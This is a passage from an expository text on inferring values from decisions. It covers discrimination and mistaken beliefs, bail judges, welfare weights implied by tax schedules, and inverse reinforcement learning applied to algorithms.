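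The analyst can still rule out the explanation that the employer has accurate beliefs and a bar of 6 for everyone. Such an employer would require a score of 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 4.5 = 6.375 from group F, so a required score of 6.75 means that either the beliefs are wrong or the bars differ. But a required score of 6.375 would not have proved that the employer was accurate and neutral, because an employer who believed the average was 3.5 and lowered the bar to 5.8 would require the same score. Bohren and colleagues note that such a combination can do harm later. If the employer lowers the bar only for entry-level jobs, the false belief will hold the group back in promotions.

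Few studies of discrimination have tested whether false beliefs caused it. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten leading economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 formally tested whether it came from tastes or from beliefs. Only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be inaccurate, and only 7 tested for it. One of the seven was the bail study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who argued that judges held exaggerated stereotypes of the risk posed by Black defendants. Bohren and colleagues think false beliefs are a reasonable alternative to the explanation given in nearly all 105 papers.

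Experience does not always correct false beliefs. A clinic that never admits a certain kind of patient, for example, never sees how much those patients would have gained. Even employers who start with correct beliefs can learn too little about workers they disfavour. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model in which early differences in treatment fade if employers learn from workers' successes, but two almost equal workers can end up with very different careers if employers learn from failures.

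### A hiring experiment that measured beliefs

Bohren and colleagues tested how much false beliefs can distort an analysis by running an experiment in which they could measure those beliefs. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India through an online marketplace to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer learned that the average score was 36.95, looked at 20 workers' profiles, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The profiles gave each worker's age, gender and country, and details such as their favourite film and whether they preferred coffee or tea, but not their score.

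The researchers then picked one of the 20 profiles and drew a random price. If the employer had offered more than that price, the worker got the price as a bonus, and the employer got one cent for each correct answer, minus the price. An employer who cared only about money therefore did best by offering one cent for each correct answer they expected. After making the offers, employers estimated each group's average score. Because each correct answer was worth one cent, the offers, these estimates and the true scores are all on the same scale.

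| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in true scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Younger workers minus those over 33 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Indian workers more, although Americans had scored slightly higher (the difference was not statistically significant). Employers believed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which more than explains the higher offers. If anything, the remaining 0.58 points suggest a slight preference for Americans. An analyst with only the offers and the true scores would wrongly conclude that employers liked hiring Indians.

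The true scores would also suggest that employers favoured women, since men scored 3.32 points higher but got offers only 1.05 cents higher. The apparent favour shrinks from 2.27 points to 0.84 when it is measured against employers' beliefs about the scores. Bohren and colleagues add that even a real preference of this kind need not be hostility to men, because some employers may think it fairer to pay people similar wages.

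The leftover amounts are weak evidence of any taste. In all three comparisons, the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in beliefs. We would expect this if cautious employers passed on only part of any difference they expected, whichever group it favoured. The experiment is much better evidence for the main point, that an analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would have reported a preference for Indian workers that employers probably did not have.

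### Asking decision-makers what they expect

If we know what an official believed about the benefits, we can infer the official's values from those beliefs instead of the true benefits, and so avoid mistaking a wrong belief for favouritism. We still need the trial to find out whether the beliefs were accurate.

The question has to be about benefit rather than outcome, because an official could know that recent cases finish the course with the most pain-free days and still be wrong about who gains most from it.

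People may also adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they have already done. Bohren and colleagues checked for this by offering a random half of the employers a large reward for accurate estimates. The two halves gave nearly identical answers, which suggests they weren't doing this. However, employers' stated beliefs about a group were only weakly correlated with their offers to it (between 0.10 and 0.15), so the averages in the table are more informative than any one person's answer. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular official was biased, because the auditor would be relying on that official's answer.

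The experiment asked only about averages. In the model, the required score also depends on an employer's beliefs about how much ability varies within a group and how reliable the test is, and most people find questions about these hard to answer. The designers of an old policy may no longer be available, or later events may have changed how they remember their expectations. Forecasts written down before the decision would be better evidence.

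### Supplying accurate information

A false belief may come from dislike. An official who looks down on a group may be quick to believe that its members would waste the good, and asking about beliefs would make that hostility look like an honest mistake. Bohren and colleagues propose giving people credible figures and seeing whether their choices change. Someone who was merely misinformed should adjust, while someone who uses the belief to justify a dislike probably won't.

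Employers in the experiment learned the true average score of each group and then saw ten more profiles. The extra amount they offered Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. In an analysis that compared each employer's offers before and after, and adjusted for the workers' age and gender, it fell from 2.02 cents to 0.37. So most of the apparent preference for Indian workers seems to have come from mistaken beliefs about the groups' average scores.

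The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents. This change was only marginally significant, but it was clearer in the analysis that compared each employer's own offers. Employers had underestimated how much better the men scored, so accurate information lowered their offers to women relative to their offers to men. Anyone who plans to reduce a disparity by correcting beliefs should first check which way the beliefs are wrong.

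The researchers did not ask about beliefs a second time, so we cannot be sure that the offers changed because the beliefs did. Some employers may instead have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Practice is a less likely explanation, because average offers hardly changed between the first ten profiles and the next ten.

A failure to respond is harder to interpret with real officials, who may doubt that the trial applies to their own patients or may be unable to change a rule on their own. The method also requires figures that are fair to every group. Bohren and colleagues cite research on baseball, where minority pitchers expected umpires to discriminate against them and changed how they pitched, which made their measured performance worse. Similarly, if staff in a clinic's trial give one group of patients less attention, the course could help that group less, and the low measured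 benefit would then seem to justify the group's low priority.

### Varying how much is known about each candidate

When employers know more about an applicant, they have less reason to rely on the group average. A gap between groups should therefore shrink as employers learn more about applicants if it comes from beliefs about the average, but remain if it comes from holding one group to a higher standard.

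Suppose each applicant in the model takes two tests of the same kind, and the employer averages the two scores. The required score is the bar plus an extra amount that makes up for the low group average. The second test halves this extra amount. The table compares the first and third employers from the earlier table.

| Employer | Group F, one test | Group F, two tests | Gap to group M, one test | Gap to group M, two tests |
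|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar, same expectations | 6.75 | 6.575 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Same bar, much lower expectations | 6.75 | 6.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both employers require a score of 6.75 with one test, so we also need their required scores with two tests to distinguish them. The second test halves the extra amount each employer requires above its bar, which lets us calculate the bar without asking anyone what they believe. The bar equals twice the required score with two tests minus the required score with one. This gives 2 × 6.575 − 6.75 = 6.4 for the first employer and 2 × 6.375 − 6.75 = 6 for the second.

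Bohren and colleagues stress that the extra information has to be of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. If we add an exam result to a school record instead, the employer may think that exams are more informative for one group than for the other, which would make the calculation fail. The method also needs enough decisions close to the cut-off to show where it lies in each condition. It separates tastes from beliefs, but it doesn't show which belief causes the gap or whether that belief is true.

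A clinic could try this by giving its staff one pain assessment for some patients and two for others. If moderate cases are much less disadvantaged when staff have two assessments, the staff's beliefs about these cases explain at least part of their low priority.

### Testing whether any preferences could explain the choices

Experiments like these need the decision-maker's cooperation. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) instead uses ordinary records to test whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs, could explain the choices. If none could, the decision-maker is making what Rambachan calls *systematic prediction mistakes*.

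The main application is to bail judges in New York City, who are supposed to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The test allows a judge to set a different risk threshold for each race and to know things that are not in the records, such as how the defendant behaved at the hearing. But it requires that, within a race, the judge release people below the threshold and detain people above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the average risk in any group of defendants of that race is at most the threshold if they were released and at least the threshold if they were detained.

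Suppose a judge releases some defendants of one race who have missed several court dates, and half of them fail to appear again. The judge's bar, meaning the highest risk of failing to appear that the judge accepts, must then be at least 50 per cent. Suppose the judge also detains some defendants of the same race who have never missed a date, at most 40 per cent of whom would have failed to appear. The bar must then be at most 40 per cent. No bar meets both conditions, so the judge could have released as many people with fewer failures to appear.

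The figure of 40 per cent is hard to establish because detained defendants can't miss their court dates. Rambachan uses the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Say this judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants who have not previously missed a court date, and 6 of them fail to appear. A more lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 similar defendants, and 12 fail to appear. Even if all 10 whom the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the total is at most 22 in 100. The stricter judge's released defendants account for 6 of these, which leaves at most 16 among the 40 detained, or 40 per cent. The calculation doesn't assume that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would, an assumption called monotonicity.

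Rambachan proves that the test needs both an exclusion restriction and an informative limit on the missing outcomes. If every recorded trait may affect the bar, we can choose a bar for each kind of defendant that fits what the judge did. Without an informative limit on the missing outcomes, we could always suppose that the judge had private information that perfectly predicted who would fail to appear.

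At least 20 per cent of the judges failed the test under several choices of excluded traits, mainly because they responded too little to the difference between defendants whose records showed very low risk and those whose records showed very high risk.

If a judge fails the test, either the judge's beliefs or the exclusion restriction is wrong. For example, a judge who thinks people with long records deserve to be in jail, whatever their risk, could fail despite having accurate beliefs. A judge with false beliefs can also pass, because passing shows only that some preferences, combined with accurate beliefs, would fit the judge's decisions. The 20 per cent is therefore a lower limit.

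The official who chose A over B could easily pass the test. If A is in severe pain and B in moderate pain, a higher weight on severe pain explains the choice, and it would also explain a record full of such choices. To expose the mistake, we would need to compare patients in equally severe pain. If the clinic keeps turning away those among them who would gain more, no weight on severity can explain that. Rambachan extends the test to treatments that change the outcome. An audit of the clinic would need this extension, because a place on the course affects how much pain a patient has.

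### Whether to use true or expected benefits

All these remedies try to recover what the decision-maker wanted, but for some purposes an auditor doesn't need to know that. If patients like B lose their places because of the official's mistake, they lose as many pain-free days as they would if the official disliked them. The implied weight of 4 correctly describes a policy that gives up B's gains for much smaller ones, even if we can't find out what the official was thinking.

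Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied values can differ from the policymaker's own if the policymaker had different beliefs about the effects, but they defend the method as a tool for course correction. Someone who sees that a rule treats patients like A as if they counted four times as much can say that this was never the intention and change the rule, whereas a description of the official's good intentions would not lead to that change.

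It also helps to know where the mistakes are. Rambachan estimates that replacing judges with an algorithm only in the very low-risk and very high-risk cases where they made mistakes would do at least as well as the existing system. Replacing judges in every case could do better or worse, depending on how bad society considers detention compared with missed court dates.

True benefits are the wrong choice when we want to predict the decision-maker's next choice or apply their values elsewhere. Suppose a new course would bring A 3 days and B 6, and this time the official knows the figures. With a weight of 4 on patients like A, we would predict that A gets the place, because 4 × 3 = 12 is more than 6. But the official weighs them equally and picks B. If someone used the old implied weights to design the new course's admission rule, the rule would give patients like A lasting priority because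 of a factual error.

Measured gains are also the wrong basis for judging a motive. For PROGRESA, accounting for measured gains in consumption lowered the inferred weight on indigenous households to 0.84 times that on others. But officials selected the first recipients before the trial had measured those gains. If they expected all households to gain about the same, the high ranking of indigenous households would imply a weight above 1. The figure of 0.84 therefore cannot show that officials wanted to give these households less weight.

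An official who decides who gets treatment has some duty to find out whom it helps, so even an honest mistake can be careless. The remedy for carelessness is better evidence, whereas an official who favours relatives may need to lose the power to choose. An auditor who finds a surprising weight can publish it with the estimates of benefit and see how the agency responds. If the agency keeps the rule without disputing the estimates, a mistaken belief becomes a less plausible explanation, although inertia or the cost of changing the rule could still be the reason.

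## Reading welfare weights from tax schedules

With an income tax, the good is money, so no trial is needed to measure the benefit because a dollar off the tax bill is worth a dollar to whoever gets it. But a one-dollar tax cut can cost the government more or less than a dollar, because people earn more or less when their taxes change. The *inverse-optimum* method uses these costs to find the welfare weights under which an existing tax schedule would be the best one available. Christiansen and Jansen's *Implicit social preferences in the Norwegian system of indirect taxation* (1978) is an early example.

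### The full cost of a one-dollar tax cut

Suppose a government cuts taxes by $1 for everyone who earns about $30,000. If nobody reacted, this would cost $1 per person. But some people who earn slightly more will work a little less to get the cut, and will then pay less tax. Some who earn slightly less will work more and pay more. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, calls the net effect on the budget a *fiscal externality*:

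cost of giving $1 to people at income y = 1 + fiscal externality at y

If a tax schedule is optimal, the government cannot do more good by moving a dollar of spending from one income group to another. This means that the welfare weight divided by the cost of making someone a dollar better off is the same at every income. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set each weight equal to that cost. If it costs $1.20 to make a cleaner a dollar better off and 60 cents to do the same for a surgeon, the schedule is optimal only if an extra dollar for the cleaner counts twice as much as one for the surgeon.

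By the envelope theorem, changes in work affect the cost in this calculation but not the benefit. Someone who drops an hour of overtime because of a small tax change was almost indifferent about working it, but the government still loses the tax on that hour.

### The weight on top earners

The calculation is simplest for the top bracket. Suppose the bracket starts at $500,000, people in it earn $1.5 million on average, and the rate is 40 per cent. Raising the rate to 41 per cent takes another $10,000 from the average member, which is 1 per cent of the $1 million they earn above the threshold.

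The increase also means that top earners keep 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 1.67 per cent. The effect on their income depends on the *elasticity of taxable income*, the percentage by which people's income falls when the share they keep falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.3, a top earner's income falls by 0.5 per cent, or $7,500, and the government loses 40 per cent of that, or $3,000. The government therefore gains only $7,000 from taking $10,000 from a top earner. Similarly, giving a top earner $1 through a tax cut costs the government 70 cents, so the weight is 0.7.

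For the general formula, let *t* be the top rate, *k* the threshold, *z* the average income in the bracket and *e* the elasticity. A small increase *dt* in the rate takes (z − k) × dt from the average member before anyone reacts. Income then falls by e × z × dt ÷ (1 − t), and the government loses *t* times that amount. Dividing the net gain in revenue by the amount taken gives the weight:

g = 1 − e × a × t ÷ (1 − t), where a = z ÷ (z − k)

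The parameter *a* describes the top of the income distribution. It is close to 1 when incomes in the bracket stretch far above the threshold, and larger when most people are just above it. Here it is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.5, and the formula gives 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.7, as before.

The table shows the weight for other elasticities and tax rates, keeping *a* at 1.5.

| Elasticity | 28% top rate | 40% top rate | 50% top rate |
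|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The tax rate is set by law, but economists have to estimate the elasticity, and they disagree. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, cite a survey of the research that puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. At a 40 per cent tax rate, that range gives weights from 0.88 down to 0.60.

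### Weights at lower incomes

Outside the top bracket, a tax cut for one income group leads some people below it to earn more and some people above it to earn less, and its cost depends on how many do each. In the United States, Hendren finds that below about the 60th percentile, or $43,000 a year, the people who earn less in response outweigh those who earn more. Giving a dollar to someone on a low income through a tax cut therefore costs the government more than a dollar. A more generous US tax credit for low earners also draws some people into work, and each of them adds to the cost because only people with jobs can get the credit. Based on earlier studies, Hendren assumes that this raises the cost by 9 per cent.

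The weights estimated from all US income tax returns for 2012, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 for most people, fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to 0.65 at the top. A poor person's dollar therefore counts 1.77 times as much as a rich person's, and Hendren's summary gives a range of roughly 1.5 to 2. The weights differ less with an elasticity of 0.1 and more with 0.5, but the poor have the higher weight in each case, mainly because of the shape of the income distribution.

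The estimates are less certain for the very highest incomes. The estimated weight rises slightly for the richest 1 per cent, but Hendren notes that the rise would disappear if their elasticity were 0.5 and the elasticity of people just below them were 0.3.

Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, calculated the costs for Germany without a formula. They estimated how 12,911 households choose their working hours, then simulated giving an extra €100 a year to one percentile of the income distribution at a time. The weight was close to 2.9 in the poorest percentile, 2.0 around the tenth and just under 1 at the twentieth. It declined only moderately above that.

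### France, Dutch parties and American reforms

Bourguignon and Spadaro's *Tax–benefit revealed social preferences* (2012) revived interest in the method. Lockwood and Weinzierl report that it found negative weights on high earners in the French tax system of 1995 unless the elasticity was small, while Hendren describes its weights at the top as close to zero. On either account, the French schedule implied much lower weights on high earners than the American one does.

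In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (2017), Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman applied the method to parties. Dutch parties publish detailed tax proposals, so an analyst can compare how several decision-makers would tax the same people. According to Lockwood and Weinzierl, earlier papers from the same project found negative weights at the top in both the existing system and the parties' proposals, unless the elasticity was small.

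Comparing parties avoids some of the uncertainty about the elasticity. If one party proposes a top rate of 40 per cent and another 50 per cent, the first party's proposal implies a higher weight on top earners for any positive elasticity. But this assumes that the parties agree on how people would react to the tax. If the first party believes the elasticity is 0.45 and the second believes it is 0.3, both give top earners a weight of 0.55, and their proposals differ only because they expect different reactions.

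Lockwood and Weinzierl tracked welfare weights in the US from 1979 to 2010. With an elasticity of 0.3, the weight on the top 1 per cent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, on a scale where the average is 1. Economists designing tax schedules usually assume a weight close to zero for the very rich. The weights were nearly the same for everyone up to the 80th percentile.

In 1980, the weight on top earners was much lower. A 1986 reform cut the top rate on earned income from 50 to 28 per cent, and in the table above, that change alone raises the weight from 0.55 to 0.83. Americans may have come to care more about the rich, or their values may have stayed the same. The reform also closed many loopholes, so the old 50 per cent rate could have overstated what high earners paid on an extra dollar.

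Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that if the schedule reflects society's values, and people believe the elasticity is within the usual range, then society cares far more about an extra dollar for the rich than economists assume. For the weight on the top 1 per cent to be close to zero, people would have to believe the elasticity is about 1.0 to 1.4. There is little sign that they do. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises US lawmakers, has used figures between 0.1 and 0.4 since 1978.

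The remaining possibility is that tax policy, as a political compromise, does not reflect what the public wants. In surveys, a large majority of Americans say that high earners should pay more, and only a minority think that officials care about ordinary citizens' concerns. This explanation seems more likely, but Lockwood and Weinzierl consider the question open. They found in their own survey that answers may depend on what respondents are told.

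### What the weight combines

The benefit in these studies is a dollar, so the weight combines how much good the dollar does with how much the recipient's wellbeing counts. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, separate the two by dividing the cost by the *marginal utility* of a dollar, meaning the wellbeing that one more dollar brings:

weight on wellbeing = cost of giving $1 ÷ marginal utility of $1

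The tax schedule doesn't show how much wellbeing a dollar adds for each person, and this second figure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a dollar for a top earner counts 0.65 times as much as a dollar for the median family, which seems to favour the family. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar adds only 3.9 per cent as much wellbeing at the average income of the top 1 per cent as it does for the median family, according to a calculation for 2007 that Lockwood and Weinzierl quote. Each unit of a top earner's wellbeing would then have to count 0.65 ÷ 0.039, or about 17 times as much as a unit of the family's.

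The method also cannot distinguish between people with the same income who face the same schedule. Bergstrom and Dodds show that the revenue effects determine only the average weight at each income. A government that gives half of its top earners a weight of 1.4 and the other half a weight of 0 would choose the same tax rate as one that gives them all 0.7. Björkegren and colleagues could ask whether PROGRESA favoured indigenous households, but an analyst could not do the same with an ordinary income tax.

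In the earlier cases, people could come first because they benefited more. Here, a group can pay low taxes because it is cheap to help, in which case its low taxes are weak evidence of how much anyone cares about it. An analyst could easily misread costs as values in the German results. At middle incomes, Isaak and Jessen find higher weights on couples than on single people, because tax cuts for couples lead many second earners to work less, and the government loses the tax they would have paid. The same analysis would assign these weights to a finance ministry that never thought about second earners, even if it meant to treat couples and single people alike.

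An inaccurate model of how taxes affect work can also make a government look callous. Earlier studies often found that the working poor had the lowest weights, sometimes zero or negative. In one widely used model, a tax break for this group draws unemployed people into jobs and leads only those earning slightly more to work less, so it costs the government very little. Isaak and Jessen's model also allows people with much higher earnings to cut their hours sharply, for instance when one partner in a couple stops working. This makes the tax break more expensive. They find that the working poor's weight is only slightly below the median household's and is above that of top earners.

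### Prices or values

Hendren treats the weights as prices for moving money between income groups through the tax system, rather than as evidence of what a society values. These prices can help to judge whether other policies are efficient.

Suppose a city has equal numbers of poor and rich residents, and a new bus lane would be worth $1 to each poor resident and cost each rich resident $1.50 in lost time. Gains minus losses come to −$0.50 for each pair of residents, so a traditional cost–benefit test would reject the lane. But the government could build it and adjust taxes so that nobody loses. Taking back $1 from a poor resident raises $1.15, because giving them a dollar costs the government $1.15. Giving $1.50 to a rich resident costs 1.5 × $0.65 = $0.98. That leaves about 17 cents per pair, which the government can share out to make everyone better off.

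This argument doesn't depend on any view about whose wellbeing matters more, and it works even if the tax schedule came about by accident. But it works only if the compensation is paid. If the government builds the lane and leaves taxes alone, the poor gain and the rich lose, and we must again decide how much each should count. The costs also apply only to small changes, because a large reform would alter how people respond to the next dollar. Hendren adds that the costs for one country can't simply be applied to another.

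Studies using the two readings have produced very different figures for the cost of inequality, mostly because they compared actual growth with different benchmarks. Hendren estimates that average household income in the US rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but that using the tax system to share the gains equally would have left each household with a gain of only about $15,000. Unequal growth was therefore worth 15 to 20 per cent less than it appeared. Lockwood and Weinzierl put the loss at only 4.3 per cent, but their benchmark was everyone's income growing at the same rate, whereas Hendren's was everyone gaining the same number of dollars. When they used Hendren's benchmark, they got 15 per cent.

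Their own estimate is three times as large with the 1980 weights as with the 2010 weights. Someone who wants to know what it costs to redistribute today can use the latest weights, but inferring what Americans value requires explaining why one year's tax law is a better guide than another's.

### Schedules that no acceptable weights can justify

With an elasticity of 0.3 and *a* at 1.5, the weight on top earners reaches zero at a tax rate of about 69 per cent. Above that it is negative, and at 75 per cent, for example, it is 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35. Cutting a rate this high would raise revenue, because top earners would earn so much more. The government could make them better off and have more money left for everyone else.

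Economists call a tax schedule *Pareto efficient* if no reform could make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Bergstrom and Dodds prove that a negative average weight at any income means such a reform exists, and they extend the result to much more complicated tax systems than earlier studies covered. Negative weights may mean that the government wants to hurt the rich, that it underestimates how strongly they respond to taxes, or that the analyst's elasticity is too high. The French and Dutch results turned negative only when the elasticity was not small, so they are poor evidence of hostility to the rich.

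Whether a schedule passes the test also depends on how realistic the model is. In simulations by Bergstrom and Dodds, a smoothed version of the US income tax was efficient. It failed the test when they restored the jumps in the tax rate between brackets, where people bunch together or switch brackets, and it also failed when they added property taxes. When people could choose only between a few working patterns, or when taxes affected wages, the weights varied much less with income. These simulations are stylised and do not show that the US could easily make everyone better off, but they suggest that a single smooth curve of weights from a simple model is less reliable than it looks.

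Spillovers include changes in wages and any effect of inequality on people who dislike it. If high taxes on the rich please everyone else by reducing inequality, an analyst who ignores this will underestimate how much the government cares about the rich. Bergstrom and Dodds show how to include such effects. They know of only one earlier efficiency test that allows wages and prices to change, Jacquet and Lehmann's *Generalized Production Efficiency* (2025), which assumes perfect competition.

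Some tax systems are not optimal under any set of welfare weights, even if weights can be negative. Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, so everyone with the same income saves the same amount. The income tax might be optimal only if top earners have a weight of 0.7, and the savings tax only if they have a weight of 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the income tax would report 0.7 and miss the inconsistency.

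### Weights based on fairness, and Sher's objection

Many people think a tax can be unfair for reasons unrelated to how well off it leaves anyone. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, first circulated in 2013, Saez and Stantcheva suggested including such views in the weights. A libertarian's weight on a person could rise with the tax that person has already paid. Someone who cares only about poverty could give equal weight to everyone below the poverty line and none to anyone else. A small reform is then desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. Weights inferred from a tax schedule therefore have more possible explanations. For example, a high weight on top earners might reflect a belief that they already pay too much.

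Sher (2024) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that weights of this kind lead to contradictions. An example with invented numbers shows how. Ann and Bob are equally able but live in regions with different taxes. One region charges each resident a fixed $12,000. The other taxes each dollar earned, which discourages work, so it collects only $10,000 from each resident but leaves them just as badly off as the fixed tax would. A libertarian gives more weight to whoever pays more tax.

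| Policy | Ann's tax | Bob's tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000, fixed sum | $10,000, on earnings |
| 2 | $11,900, fixed sum | $10,100, on earnings |
| 3 | $9,900, on earnings | $12,100, fixed sum |
| 4 | $10,000, on earnings | $12,000, fixed sum |

Policy 2 is better than policy 1 because it moves $100 of tax from Ann, who pays more, to Bob. Going from policy 2 to policy 3 swaps the kinds of tax but leaves both people as well off as before, so the weighted gains and losses are zero and the two policies count as equally good. Policy 4 is better than policy 3 because Bob now pays more and gets $100 back. Swapping the taxes again turns policy 4 into policy 1 and leaves both people as well off as before, so policy 1 is better than itself. The government collects $22,000 under every policy, so differences in revenue cannot explain the contradiction.

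Sher shows that such cycles appear whenever the weights are not essentially utilitarian, even among policies that differ only slightly. Fleurbaey and Maniquet made a similar criticism in 2018 but did not work out exactly which weights are consistent.

One defence is that the weights are meant only for judging small changes to the current schedule, so nobody needs to rank distant alternatives. Sher replies that if the current schedule is not optimal, we have to consider others. And once we know why some people get more weight, we can work out their weights under any schedule and compare the results. A libertarian with a consistent ranking of tax policies would also disagree with the libertarian weights on some policies, so a survey that assigned them those weights would misrepresent their views.

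Sher thinks the trouble comes from combining fairness with the Pareto principle, and would rather give up the principle. Someone who values fairness for its own sake should sometimes accept a fairer tax that leaves everyone slightly worse off. The generalised weights never allow this, because they count only individuals' gains and losses.

Bergstrom and Dodds point out that the objection does not apply to their own weights, because each person's wellbeing has a weight that does not change with the policy. They still warn against using these weights to judge large reforms. Many different sets of weights fit the same schedule, and they lead to the same conclusions about small changes but can lead to different ones about large changes. An auditor can therefore say what a small change to the schedule would have to be worth, but needs a separate argument to say which principle the government was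 following or what it would think of a very different tax.

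## Inferring the values of algorithms and AI models

Designers usually write down what an algorithm should maximise, but its values may still need to be inferred. The objective is often something easy to measure, and its effect on people depends on how that measure relates to what they need.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost to treat, and the programme used that prediction as a proxy for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of about 50,000 patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and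 white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If the benefit of extra care is proportional to the number of chronic conditions, and there is no base value, the equal scores imply that a Black patient's benefit counted 3.8 ÷ 4.8 = 0.79 times as much as a white patient's. This figure is rough because the study measured how ill patients were, not how much the programme would help them.

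Rosenfeld and Xu show that maximising accuracy amounts to maximising a social welfare function in which everyone has the same weight and a person's benefit is a correct prediction about them. By that standard, the health-care algorithm treated the two groups alike, so an auditor who read only its objective would have found nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost and reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to the company about the algorithm in 2019, and in 2024 the US health department told federally funded providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Unlike officials, algorithms of this kind score everyone, so an auditor can use a full ranking in the two-step procedure.

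### Inferring a reward from behaviour over time

Many algorithms make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. In *reinforcement learning*, designers specify a numerical reward, and the algorithm learns a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a given policy.

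Ng and Russell (2000) set out the basic condition in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the situation. The observed policy is optimal if, for every other action *a*,

(P* − P(a)) × (I − γP*)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each situation. P* contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed policy, and P(a) contains the probabilities if the algorithm takes action *a* instead. I is the identity matrix, and γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. Multiplying (I − γP*)⁻¹ by R gives the total future reward from each situation, so the condition means that switching to another action never increases this total.

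A reward of zero everywhere always makes the observed policy optimal, because every policy then earns the same reward. Many less trivial rewards also make it optimal. Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring rewards that make the observed policy much better than the alternatives, but meeting this criterion is not evidence that a reward is the right one.

Suppose the clinic's scheduling algorithm sends every patient to an assessment, and every assessed patient then gets treatment. One possible reward is 10 points for each treatment. Another is 4 points for each assessment and 6 for each treatment. Both give 10 points per patient and lead to the same behaviour. If the clinic runs out of treatment places, though, an algorithm with the first reward gains no points by ordering more assessments, while one with the second keeps ordering them.

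Later work shows that more data can remove some of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies decision-makers whose choices are partly random. An analyst can assign any long-run value to each situation and still find a reward that fits the behaviour. But if the same decision-maker acts in two sufficiently different environments, the analyst can identify the reward up to a constant. The clinic that runs out of places is such a second environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Either reward predicts what the algorithm will do next week in the same clinic, but only one predicts what it will do when treatment stops.

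Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that a single best estimate of the reward is not useful, and that analysts should report the whole set of rewards that fit the observed choices. He starts from Afriat's theorem in consumer economics, which gives an exact test of whether any such reward exists.

Suppose an algorithm divides a monthly budget of 12 between hours of care for severe and moderate cases. In January a severe hour costs 1 and a moderate hour costs 2, and the algorithm buys 2 severe hours and 5 moderate ones. In February the prices are reversed, and it buys 5 severe hours and 2 moderate ones. Each month it could have bought the other month's bundle for 9, but it spent 12 on the one it chose. No objective that always counts more care as better can explain both choices. If the data contain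 no such contradiction, many objectives fit, and Krishnamurthy uses all of these objectives to predict a range of future choices.

### Goals and planning errors

These methods assume that the decision-maker is good at pursuing its goal or fails in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. A change in one can offset a change in the other and leave behaviour the same, as with weights and benefits.

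Suppose the scheduling algorithm always gives the place to the patient who would gain less. It may be rewarded for small gains and plan perfectly. It may be rewarded for large gains but have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or it may have no goal and follow a fixed rule. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every case, so more observations cannot distinguish between them.

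Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because explanations like these three are always close to the simplest available. Anyone with a short program for the behaviour can turn it into any of them by adding a few lines. The true account of a decision-maker who makes mistakes is likely to be longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

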